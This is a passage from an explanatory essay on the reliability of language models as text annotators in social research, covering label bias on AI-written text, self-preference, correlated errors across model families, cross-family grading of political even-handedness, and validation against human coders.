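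These models are old, and they annotated machine translations of interviews from a setting that is probably rare in their training data. The exact errors are unlikely to recur, but the test works for any annotator with a validation sample. It is especially relevant when a study compares people who use chatbots with people who don't, because the two groups probably differ in age, education and language. If an annotator misreads one group more often, researchers may attribute the resulting difference to the chatbot, and they can't predict the direction of that bias without measuring the errors.

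Errors can also depend on whom a text is about. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on AI-written texts about 34 identity groups. The model's F1 score for hate speech ranged from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians. If AI changes which groups people write about, measured hate speech could change even if the true amount stays the same.

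### Missing labels can bias the rest

Sometimes a model annotator returns no usable label. It may refuse to process an offensive post, a provider's content filter may block the request, or the answer may not match any allowed category. Researchers who drop these posts assume, often without noticing, that the dropped posts resemble the labeled ones.

Becker and colleagues hand-labelled 124 texts from a newer collection of AI-written texts because GPT-5-mini gave no valid label for them. Seventy of these (56 percent) were hateful, compared with about 31 percent of the whole collection. The count does not separate refusals from badly formatted answers, but dropping these texts would still have removed a disproportionate share of the hateful ones.

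Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are toxic, and an otherwise perfect annotator refuses to label 20 percent of the toxic posts and 1 percent of the rest. The labeled posts include 80 toxic ones out of 971, so measured toxicity is 8.2 percent instead of 10. Now suppose people start using AI to write more politely worded insults, and the annotator refuses only 5 percent of toxic posts. Measured toxicity rises to 9.6 percent, although the true rate hasn't changed. An annotator that marked the polite insults as harmless would instead lower measured toxicity.

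Researchers can check how much the missing posts could change the result by counting them all as harmless and then all as toxic. In this example, that gives a range of 8.0 to 10.9 percent before and 9.5 to 10.9 percent after. The ranges overlap, so researchers can't conclude from the labels that the share of toxic posts rose.

### Fake-news detectors mistook AI writing for falsehood

The best-known evidence that annotators treat AI-written text differently comes from *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), in which Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained ten classifiers to separate true news from fake. ChatGPT wrote half of the fake articles, and people wrote the other half and all of the true ones.

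On celebrity news, the detectors caught 98 to 100 percent of fake articles written by ChatGPT but only 56 to 78 percent of those written by people. When ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, the detectors recognized only 24 to 58 percent of the paraphrases as true, compared with 80 to 93 percent of true articles written by people. With such a detector, misinformation would appear to rise if journalists began polishing true articles with AI.

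*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) traced detectors' bias toward labeling AI-written news as fake to their training data. Detectors trained only on human-written news did almost as well on AI-written news. The bias appeared when all the AI-written articles in the training data were fake, because detectors could then use authorship to identify fake news. When half of the true training articles were AI-written and all of the fake ones were human-written, the bias reversed, and a detector caught only 20 percent of AI-written fake news.

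Su, Zhuo and colleagues reduced the bias by adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of true news to the training data, after which the detectors recognized 89 to 95 percent of such paraphrases as true. These detectors were small classifiers that had learned the task from lopsided examples. A language model that follows a written prompt doesn't learn the task that way, so the 2023 result doesn't show that current models have the same bias, though it is a reason to test them for it.

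### Hate and toxicity labels depend on which model wrote the text

For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about identity groups and had people label 7,838 of the texts. They then tested eight hate-speech detectors, including Google's Perspective. Perspective's F1 score was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Most detectors did worse on human-written text than on the AI-written texts overall.

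False alarms explain much of the drop on GPT-4's text. Perspective correctly classified 81.5 percent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3 percent of GPT-4's. Over half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearing, often for emphasis, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. If posts like these became common, Perspective's scores would show a rise in hate speech that had not happened. But many of the texts came from jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training and can produce a lot of profanity. Asking a chatbot to tidy up a comment is unlikely to produce such text.

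Becker and colleagues reran the detectors on these texts in 2026 and again found large differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and worse results on human-written text. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) also found that accuracy was 20 percent higher on text written by GPT-3 than on human-written text. In all of these comparisons, however, the human-written and AI-written texts came from different datasets, so the gap could come from the subjects, the style of the platform or the human labels, as well as from who wrote the text.

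Those tests mostly used specialized classifiers. Becker and colleagues' check of GPT-5-mini is more informative about current practice because it tested a recent language model following a labelling prompt. The model's labels differed from the human ones on 6.2 percent of GPT-3.5's texts, 16.7 percent of GPT-4's and 28.9 percent of those by OPT, an older Meta model. OPT's texts were often incoherent, and the human labellers had also disagreed about them. They had agreed almost perfectly about GPT-4's texts, so ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the differences there. Across all six sources of text, GPT-5-mini labelled harmless text as hateful far more often than it labelled hateful text as harmless. Measurements made with such an annotator could show a change in hate speech when people had only switched from one chatbot to another.

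The same study contains an example of circular measurement. TweetHate, an open classifier, was the most accurate detector on the human-labelled texts, but OpenAI's moderation tool was the most accurate on the newer texts, which GPT-5-mini had labelled. Becker and colleagues suggest that the tool did so well because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini.

### AI editing can change a stance score

A better test of AI authorship would compare the same post before and after AI rewrites it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics and to preserve the original voice and meaning. Five classifiers per topic then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

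Posts scored more in favour of every topic in the main dataset after Google's Gemma 3 edited them, except for atheism, where scores moved towards "against". Other models produced broadly similar shifts. The researchers conclude that AI editing changes the opinions people express, and their simulations suggest that a small shift could grow as it spreads through a social network.

But the classifiers score a text by how closely it resembles human-written posts for and against the topic. AI editing often makes posts more upbeat, and an upbeat post may resemble a supportive one even if the author's position is the same. This could also explain a shift towards "in favour" on nearly every topic, although it fits the result for atheism less well. As a check, the researchers told the editing models to adopt various ideologies, and the scores moved in the expected directions. This is good evidence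 that the scores respond to real changes of opinion, but it doesn't rule out that they also respond to style. People could settle this by labelling the original and edited posts without knowing which was which.

### Models favour AI-written text, and sometimes their own

An annotator may also rate AI-written text more highly because of how it reads. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models usually chose AI-written descriptions of products and scientific papers over human-written ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed that study's final data, in which five models compared human-written descriptions with ones written by the same five models. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time.

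The reanalysis also tested whether models favoured their own writing. Żatuchin first accounted for how strongly the models as a group preferred each writer's text, and for how often each model chose AI-written text in general. The estimated extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points, so any effect here is small compared with the models' shared preference for AI-written text. The shared preference is the more serious problem for a study that compares AI-assisted posts with human ones, because replacing the annotator with another model may not remove it.

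These choices also depended on the order of the two descriptions, which decided about 40 percent of the items in a typical run. Missing answers also affected the results. When GPT-3.5 compared GPT-4's film summaries with human ones, three runs of the same test produced 22, 94 and 142 unusable answers, and GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's summaries in 54, 66 and 70 percent of the usable answers. The missing answers may not explain the whole increase, since GPT-3.5's tendency to choose the second summary also varied between runs.

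Other tests of self-preference give mixed results, as Ansari and Awuni's did. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how each judge rated models from its own family with how other judges rated them. Gemma models did 3.8 points better with their own family's judge and Llama models 2.6 points better, but Qwen models did 2.8 points worse. Style explains part of self-preference. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced it by a third to a half.

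A detailed codebook may not prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that model judges still favoured their own answers when scoring against specific criteria, and more strongly when they identified an answer as their own. Familiar wording did not fully explain this bias. Among the answers most predictable to the judge, it remained clear for computer code but almost vanished for medical advice.

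Hiding who wrote a text may reduce a model's preference for its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge lists of story requirements that they had selected from a common pool, so there was no prose style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection. They scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another model's, whoever had really made it. Ansari and colleagues, however, found slightly less self-preference when they showed the models' names, so the effect of naming the author is not consistent. Removing notes such as "written with ChatGPT" before labelling is still an easy precaution.

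In all of these preference tests, models chose or scored texts such as product descriptions, story feedback and answers to questions. None of the tests had models judge whether a comment was toxic or what position it took, so they don't show whether a model that prefers polished prose also rates polished insults as less hostile. Testing that would require pairs of posts with the same meaning, one written by a person and the other reworded by AI, with human labels for both and separate error rates for each version.

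## Does labelling with another company's model help?

A Claude model may be lenient towards text that Claude wrote. Having GPT or Gemini label the text as well removes one source of error, the extra support that Awuni and colleagues found judges giving to answers from their own model family. It does much less about mistakes that most language models share, which also make the models agree with each other.

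Suppose two models label posts as toxic or not toxic, and each gets 10 percent of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1 percent of posts. They give the same label to 82 percent of posts, and 1.2 percent of those shared labels are wrong. Now suppose each model still gets 10 percent wrong, but they tend to mislabel the same posts, so both are wrong about 5.5 percent of all posts. They now agree on 91 percent of posts, but 6 percent of the shared labels are wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct.

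Disagreement between two models is easier to interpret than agreement. If a post has one correct label and the models give it different ones, at least one model is wrong. Two models that disagree on 18 percent of posts therefore have error rates that add up to at least 18 percent, so at least one of them is wrong about 9 percent of posts or more. The disagreement rate doesn't set a maximum for the errors, because it leaves out posts that both models gave the same wrong label.

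Some questions don't have one correct label. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight laboratories place Middle Eastern parties on scales from −10 to +10. One scale ran from opposing the regime to supporting it. Five models put Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Syria's government and now runs the country, at −9 or −10, and the other four put it between +7 and +8. The models gave the same facts in their explanations, but the question didn't specify which regime it meant, so the first five rated the group's attitude to the old regime and the other four rated its attitude to the new one.

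### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have given 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Chance is a slightly low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also pick those more often.

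Using a model from a different company reduced shared errors less than one might hope. On Helm, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. On the second leaderboard the gap was about 7 points, and a shared base architecture added about 8 more. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors overlapped. A researcher who picks the best model from each of two companies will get fewer errors, but the second model will be worse at exposing the first model's errors.

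Company names may not show whether two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two.

A label such as "hostile" depends on judgement, unlike an exam question, which has an answer key. The same researchers came closer to this kind of labelling when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared those ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because each error is the model's rating minus the human one, so when the human rating is wrong, both models appear to make the same mistake.

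A similar problem affects a result on forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But some of the correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. If three people independently give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical once it lands. A fair comparison would calculate human forecasters' errors on the same questions in the same way.

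The direction of the models' errors is more convincing evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Researchers can convert a correlation between errors into an *effective number* of judges, meaning the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with the same variance, v (a measure of how widely they spread), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the judges' summed errors is k × v, plus r × v for each of the k × (k − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

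variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For n independent judges, the variance of the average would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The table shows the formula's results for other panel sizes at the same correlation.

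| Models on the panel | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

A second model adds less than half as much as an independent judge would, and the sixth through ninth models together add less than a quarter as much. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates were right about 94 percent of the time.

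All nine models gave the same answer for 319 sentence pairs, but 29 of those answers were wrong. When every model was wrong, they had usually labelled a pair as a contradiction when most people did not. A model that makes this mistake might also label ordinary disagreement as hostility, though a test on sentence pairs can't establish this.

Difficult items, which could make any group of judges fail together, explain little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs on which people disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Some of the "errors" may still have been reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the 100 people were split. The human annotators were not fully independent either, but their effective number on these sentences was 5.79, well over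 twice the models' figure. On two other sets of sentences, the effective number was 2.35 for the models and 4.78 for people, and 2.48 for the models and 4.03 for people.

For a study of trends, even 2.18 may be too high, because the formula assumes that errors would cancel out in a large enough panel of independent judges. The false decline in the toxicity example would not cancel out, even with nine models that were fully independent by the formula's standard.

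#### Evidence from tasks closer to social research

Labelling hostility or misinformation differs from judging sentence pairs, answering exam questions or making forecasts. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested a more similar task, recognizing false claims. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made them false by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different families then judged the statements without looking anything up. When a number had been changed, all three models accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For changed names, it was 18 times as often.

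Sending humans only the texts on which models disagree is a common way to save effort, but it would miss all of these cases. Evidence from outside the models did work. When the same three models received a trusted reference text with each statement, they never unanimously accepted a false one. Real fact-checking is harder than this test because someone first has to find a trustworthy reference.

Outside evidence also mattered in Gara's study of Middle Eastern parties. The models agreed closely across all the scales, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 that stayed the same as the panel grew from five models to nine. In a small pilot, one model rescored the parties using documents such as party platforms, which changed its scores more than switching to a different model would have. The models may have agreed partly because they had absorbed the same general impressions of each party. Gara describes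 the agreement as evidence that the scores are reproducible, not that they are correct.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used a panel of three model judges to rate how far chatbot answers leaned left or right. On 100 answers, the panel's average rating had a correlation of 0.626 with the average of three human raters. The researchers chose answers of the type on which the model judges agreed least, so the correlation may be higher for other types of answer. The panel was good enough to detect a general lean, but its rating of a particular answer often differed from people's ratings.

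### Claude as a judge of political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test in which Claude was both a subject and the annotator, with a competitor's model used to check the results. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's two answers and judged whether they were equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Separate scores covered refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

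| Model | Even-handedness score, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The objection to this design is that an AI should not grade its own bias. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed as Anthropic understands the term, then has Claude grade answers by the same idea. If Claude came out of training treating a loaded phrase as neutral, it could use the phrase in its answers and miss it when grading. A related problem may affect *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reused the 1,350 pairs to test models its researchers had trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's writing, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. The researchers warn that Haiku may have favoured the style of a related model, and they treat the scores only as a sign of the direction of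 change.

Anthropic's first argument for automated grading is that its earlier manual version could not practically cover thousands of prompts. It has also published the prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. Its main evidence against grader bias comes from regrading part of the data with other models. Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94 percent of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, and Sonnet and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time. Sonnet also ranked two competitors slightly above both Claude models, which simple favouritism would not produce.

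The higher agreement shows that the models were more consistent than people, but not that they were more accurate, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude agreed with the human graders. Agreement of 92 percent is also less impressive when most answers pass. The six scores average 89.5 percent, and two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree about 81 percent of the time. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8 percent of pairs, which is more than the 3-point spread among the top four models, so the order of those four means little. Anthropic describes them as similarly even-handed.

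On individual pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet almost as often as Opus did. The difference between families was larger in the models' overall scores, where Sonnet's had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus's and 0.86 with GPT-5's. A few disagreements can lower the correlation like this if they are concentrated in one model's answers, and many of the disagreements concerned Llama 4.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5's grades differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, so staff read the disputed answers. GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, perhaps by observing that the issue is complex. It had also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude had failed such pairs. Some of the difference may be technical,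 because the graders produced their scores in different ways and Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both.

Using a second model family helped here by leading the researchers to a specific ambiguity that affected one company's score far more than the others'. A third model could not have resolved the ambiguity, because someone has to decide whether a polite non-answer counts as even-handed. GPT-5 was also following Anthropic's instructions, so it could reveal quirks in how Claude applied the definition of even-handedness but could not test the definition itself.

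### Asking the public instead

People can rate political slant without any model's help. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), from Stanford's business school, describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They then had Americans compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views.

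Agreement between Democrats and Republicans is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models. The two groups have opposite political leanings, so any partisan bias should push their ratings apart. Republicans did see a bigger slant than Democrats, but they mostly agreed on its direction. Two models trained on similar text may well be biased in the same direction, so they could agree because of that shared bias.

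The public's ratings partly match Claude's. Google's models did well in both tests, but models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-largest perceived slant, while Claude gave xAI's Grok 4 a score of 96 percent. Both results could be correct, because the survey came out in May 2025, before Grok 4, and measured something else. A model might write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when someone asks whether to keep the death penalty. The survey also predates GPT-5, which showed less political bias than earlier OpenAI models in the company's own testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

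Public opinion is not a reliable measure of accuracy either. Harrison reports that Hall accepts that people may see an accurate answer as slanted or an inaccurate one as neutral. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall suggests that companies could regularly survey small groups and train an AI to predict their ratings, but said in 2025 that AI could not yet do this accurately. Even an accurate AI would need new human ratings from time to time, because political language changes.

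### When model families disagree

Models can disagree as well as share mistakes. In the 14-paper reanalysis, agreement between pairs of models was sometimes as low as 0.16, and research on AI and employment shows disagreement even more clearly. Economists often estimate a job's *exposure* to AI by giving a language model a description of each task in the job and a written rubric for rating how much AI could help with the task or take it over. The model is therefore rating what its own technology could do. The economists then test whether employment has changed more in highly exposed jobs.

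Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the most widely used version of this method with three newer models, keeping the rubric and task descriptions the same. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and in some comparisons the models agreed on only 57 percent of tasks. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* names the newer models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and reports that these and the original GPT-4 rated between 14 and 51 percent of the average job's tasks as exposed. One model rated 3 percent of occupations as high-risk, and another rated 51 percent.

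The researchers found that the models' rankings of jobs by exposure barely correlated. Claude, for example, rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. If one model had simply been stricter than another, the totals would have differed but the order of the jobs would have stayed the same, and a study comparing more and less exposed jobs might have reached a similar conclusion with either model.

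The choice of model affected the economic findings. When Yin and colleagues compared how employment changed over time for more and less exposed workers, the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on which model scored exposure. When they compared counties, one model's scores showed a statistically significant fall in employment where exposure was higher, and another's showed a rise that was not significant. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin writes that exposure predicted job losses under one model and gains under another. The evidence for gains is weak, because an estimate that is not significant is compatible with no effect. The safer conclusion is that a reported loss of jobs can disappear when a different model does the scoring.

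A study that used only one model would not have revealed this, so cross-family labelling was very useful here. But it could not identify the right scores. Yin suggests there may be no single right set, because "exposure" can mean that AI could do part of a task, do most of it, make workers more productive or eliminate the job. The researchers state that "the approach is circular" and recommend reporting results from several models.

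Reporting the range is better than averaging the results. The AI company Cohere (2026) lists ensemble methods, which combine several sets of results, among the research responses to the limits of exposure scores. Averaging 14 and 51 percent gives 32.5 percent, which looks precise but may not correspond to any sensible definition of exposure. Similarly, in Gara's study, an average near the middle of the scale would describe the Syrian group's attitude to neither regime.

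Surveys of workers can provide a check that doesn't depend on models' ratings. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about the tasks for which they used generative AI. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. The scores may still be right, because workers may not yet use AI for everything it can do. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it. But studies of AI's effects on employment often need data on actual use, which a survey provides.

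### Three families and a human audit

*Conflict or Strategy?* (Sobhy, 2026) combined several model families with human checking to label French newspaper headlines, and reported where each fell short. It covered 28,592 headlines from 2022 to 2025 about two parties, the radical-left La France insoumise and the radical-right Rassemblement National. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 labelled each headline independently under the same codebook, and the study used the majority label. Two people trained in political communication then labelled 400 of the headlines without seeing the models' labels.

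The study is about newspapers, but researchers could use the same design to measure AI with AI. The table gives odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means a label was more common for Rassemblement National and a figure below 1 means it was more common for La France insoumise.

| What the headline does | GPT-OSS | Llama | Mistral | Majority label matches human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a political attack or clash | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 89.8% |
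| Treats politics as an electoral contest | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 93.2% |
| Treats the party as legitimate, illegitimate or neither | 1.52* | 1.32* | 0.98* | 74.5% |

*Odds ratio for the "illegitimate" label.

The labels from all three models associated La France insoumise with conflict and Rassemblement National with electoral strategy. Two models' labels also showed headlines treating Rassemblement National as illegitimate more often, but Mistral's showed no difference. Sobhy therefore treats the first two patterns as the main findings and the third as a tendency, a distinction that a team using only GPT-OSS would have had no reason to make.

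The three models' labels differed much more on totals than on comparisons. In an extra test, Mistral labelled 63 percent of the headlines as negative, GPT-OSS 50 percent and Llama 36 percent, but with all three, negative headlines were somewhat more common for La France insoumise. A claim such as "half of political headlines are negative" would therefore depend mostly on which model did the labelling.

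In the human audit, the final label matched the human label more often when more of the models agreed. For conflict, it matched 94 percent of the time when all three agreed and 69 percent when only two did. For legitimacy, the figures were 93 and 60 percent, falling to 31 percent when all three gave different answers. It therefore makes sense for people to check disputed headlines first, as long as they also check some unanimous ones. About 1 in 17 unanimous conflict labels was still wrong by the human standard, and comparing the models could not have revealed those errors.

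Voting added little on conflict. Llama's labels alone matched the human labels 90.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the majority vote did. On electoral strategy and legitimacy, the vote did better than any single model. Researchers usually can't tell in advance which model will be best, so using three has the practical benefit of avoiding a poor choice.

Shared training data remained a concern, because all three models had probably learned from French political news and might have absorbed the patterns they were supposed to measure. Sobhy reasoned that if the models were repeating remembered coverage, they should agree less about headlines from 2025, which they were less likely to have seen. Agreement on conflict fell only slightly, from 85.4 to 84.2 percent, and agreement on electoral strategy rose. As Sobhy acknowledges, this rules out only the simplest version of the problem.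 Models could still apply an old impression of a party to a new headline.

Party names could cause such an error, since Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that several models changed their labels when a statement carried a different party's name. The human coders also saw the names, so their agreement with the models doesn't rule out that the names biased both. Swapping the two parties' names in the same headlines and labelling them again would test this directly. The conflict label is probably less prone to this bias than the legitimacy label, because its codebook requires an explicit verb of confrontation, such as "attacks" or "denounces".

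Sobhy checked whether errors differed by party for one label, which marks a party as the aggressor. The majority label caught 58 percent of the true cases for La France insoumise and 48 percent for Rassemblement National. It was wrongly applied to 2.3 percent of the other headlines about the first party and to none about the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Sobhy concludes that the errors were similar for both parties. But the audit contained only 36 true cases for the first party and 23 for the second. In the full collection, the models marked the parties as aggressors in 8.6 and 6.3 percent of headlines. Putting the audit's error rates into the formula for measured prevalence gives true rates of about 11 and 13 percent, which reverses the finding. That correction isn't reliable, because the audit deliberately included a disproportionate number of difficult headlines.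 Still, the measured gap of about two points is too small for an audit of this size to confirm, even though three model families agreed on its direction.

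## What does agreement with human coders prove?

In Sobhy's study, only a check against human coders could expose the errors that all three models shared. Such checks are the standard test of a model annotator. High agreement shows that the model can stand in for those coders on those texts, but the labels may still not measure hostility or misinformation if the coders had a vague codebook, biases of their own or help from AI.

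### How a human check works

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, describe a procedure for labeling large collections of texts. Researchers write a codebook and draw two separate random samples of at least 100 to 200 texts each, which people label. The researchers test prompts on the first sample, run the best one on the whole collection, and then compare the model's labels with the human labels in the second sample. They need the second sample because a prompt adjusted to fit one set of texts will look better on that set than on others.

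Coders should work independently and shouldn't know which group or period a text comes from. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of language models' susceptibility to misinformation, people graded models' replies from shuffled sheets that left out the experimental condition. A study of ChatGPT's effects could also hide each post's date. Otherwise, coders who expect AI to make debate more civil may judge later posts more generously.

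Lin and Zhang's minimum is too small for rare categories. If 5 percent of posts are toxic, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 toxic ones. A model that catches 8 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 94 percent. With so few cases, researchers could easily miss the drop in sensitivity from 80 to 50 percent that produced a false trend in the toxicity example.

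### Raw agreement can hide a useless annotator

The simplest summary of a human check is the percentage of texts on which the model and the coder agree. If 5 percent of posts are toxic, a model that marks none of them agrees with a perfect coder 95 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

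Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their own share of "toxic" labels. Here the coder marks 5 percent of posts as toxic and the model marks none, so by chance they would agree on 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 percent of posts. Observed agreement is also 95 percent, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way and also works with more than two coders.

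The table compares this model with the annotator from the toxicity example, assuming that the human labels are correct.

| Annotator | Posts that are toxic | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing as toxic | 5% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.98 | 10% | 96.2% | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.98 | 1% | 97.8% | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity 0.71, specificity 0.98 | 10% | 95.3% | 0.73 |

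With the same error rates, kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.41 when toxic posts become rarer, so a kappa from one dataset is a poor guide to another. When AI-assisted posts reduce average sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.71, kappa falls only from 0.79 to 0.73. Both values count as "substantial" agreement under a common rule of thumb, but that loss of sensitivity was enough to create a false fall in measured toxicity. To detect this problem, researchers have to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each period or group.

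A mediocre kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. Two coders in *Beyond Belief* graded 60 replies for harm on a three-point scale. They agreed on 70 percent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.54. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.67. Only 2 of their 18 disagreements crossed the threshold that mattered for the study's outcome.

### Many published checks are thin

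Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that prompted language models to measure social concepts, across 50 tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of these tasks, five of which supplied data for a paper's main study. For 28 of the other 42, the papers offered only one kind of evidence, most often a comparison with existing labels or measurements. One paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated the labels only for the concept most central to its research question.

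The comparisons were often weak. Most used percent agreement or a measure of association such as a correlation, which can make labels look more reliable than they are. In one case, people labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts. Even if those 50 were a random sample and the model got every one right, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 6 percent, or about 4,000 posts. If the category covered 5 percent of posts, a sample of 50 would contain two or three true cases on average, and about one sample in 13 would contain none.

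A model that scores well on someone else's data still needs to be checked on the new data. Many test sets are public, so a model may have been trained on the texts and their labels. It can then score well from memory and do worse on new posts. To reduce this risk, Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, used data from password-protected archives or directly from other researchers. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 recent social science articles, refining each prompt on 250 texts and testing it on 1,000 others.

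Median accuracy was 85 percent, and the median F1 score was 0.71. But in nine of the tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases, or more than half of its positive labels were wrong. Even within one collection of political speeches, its F1 score was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. The worst failures are not apparent from raw agreement, since accuracy never fell below 67 percent while F1 fell as low as 0.06.

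In 20 of the 27 tasks, GPT-4's sensitivity was higher than its precision, which means it marked more texts as positive than the human coders had. Researchers who counted its labels would have overestimated how common those categories were. Newer models would probably do better on average. Pangakis and Wolken couldn't establish that memorization explains the higher scores in earlier studies, because their own tasks may have been harder. Still, the variation between tasks is a good reason to check each one.

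### The right label for the wrong reason

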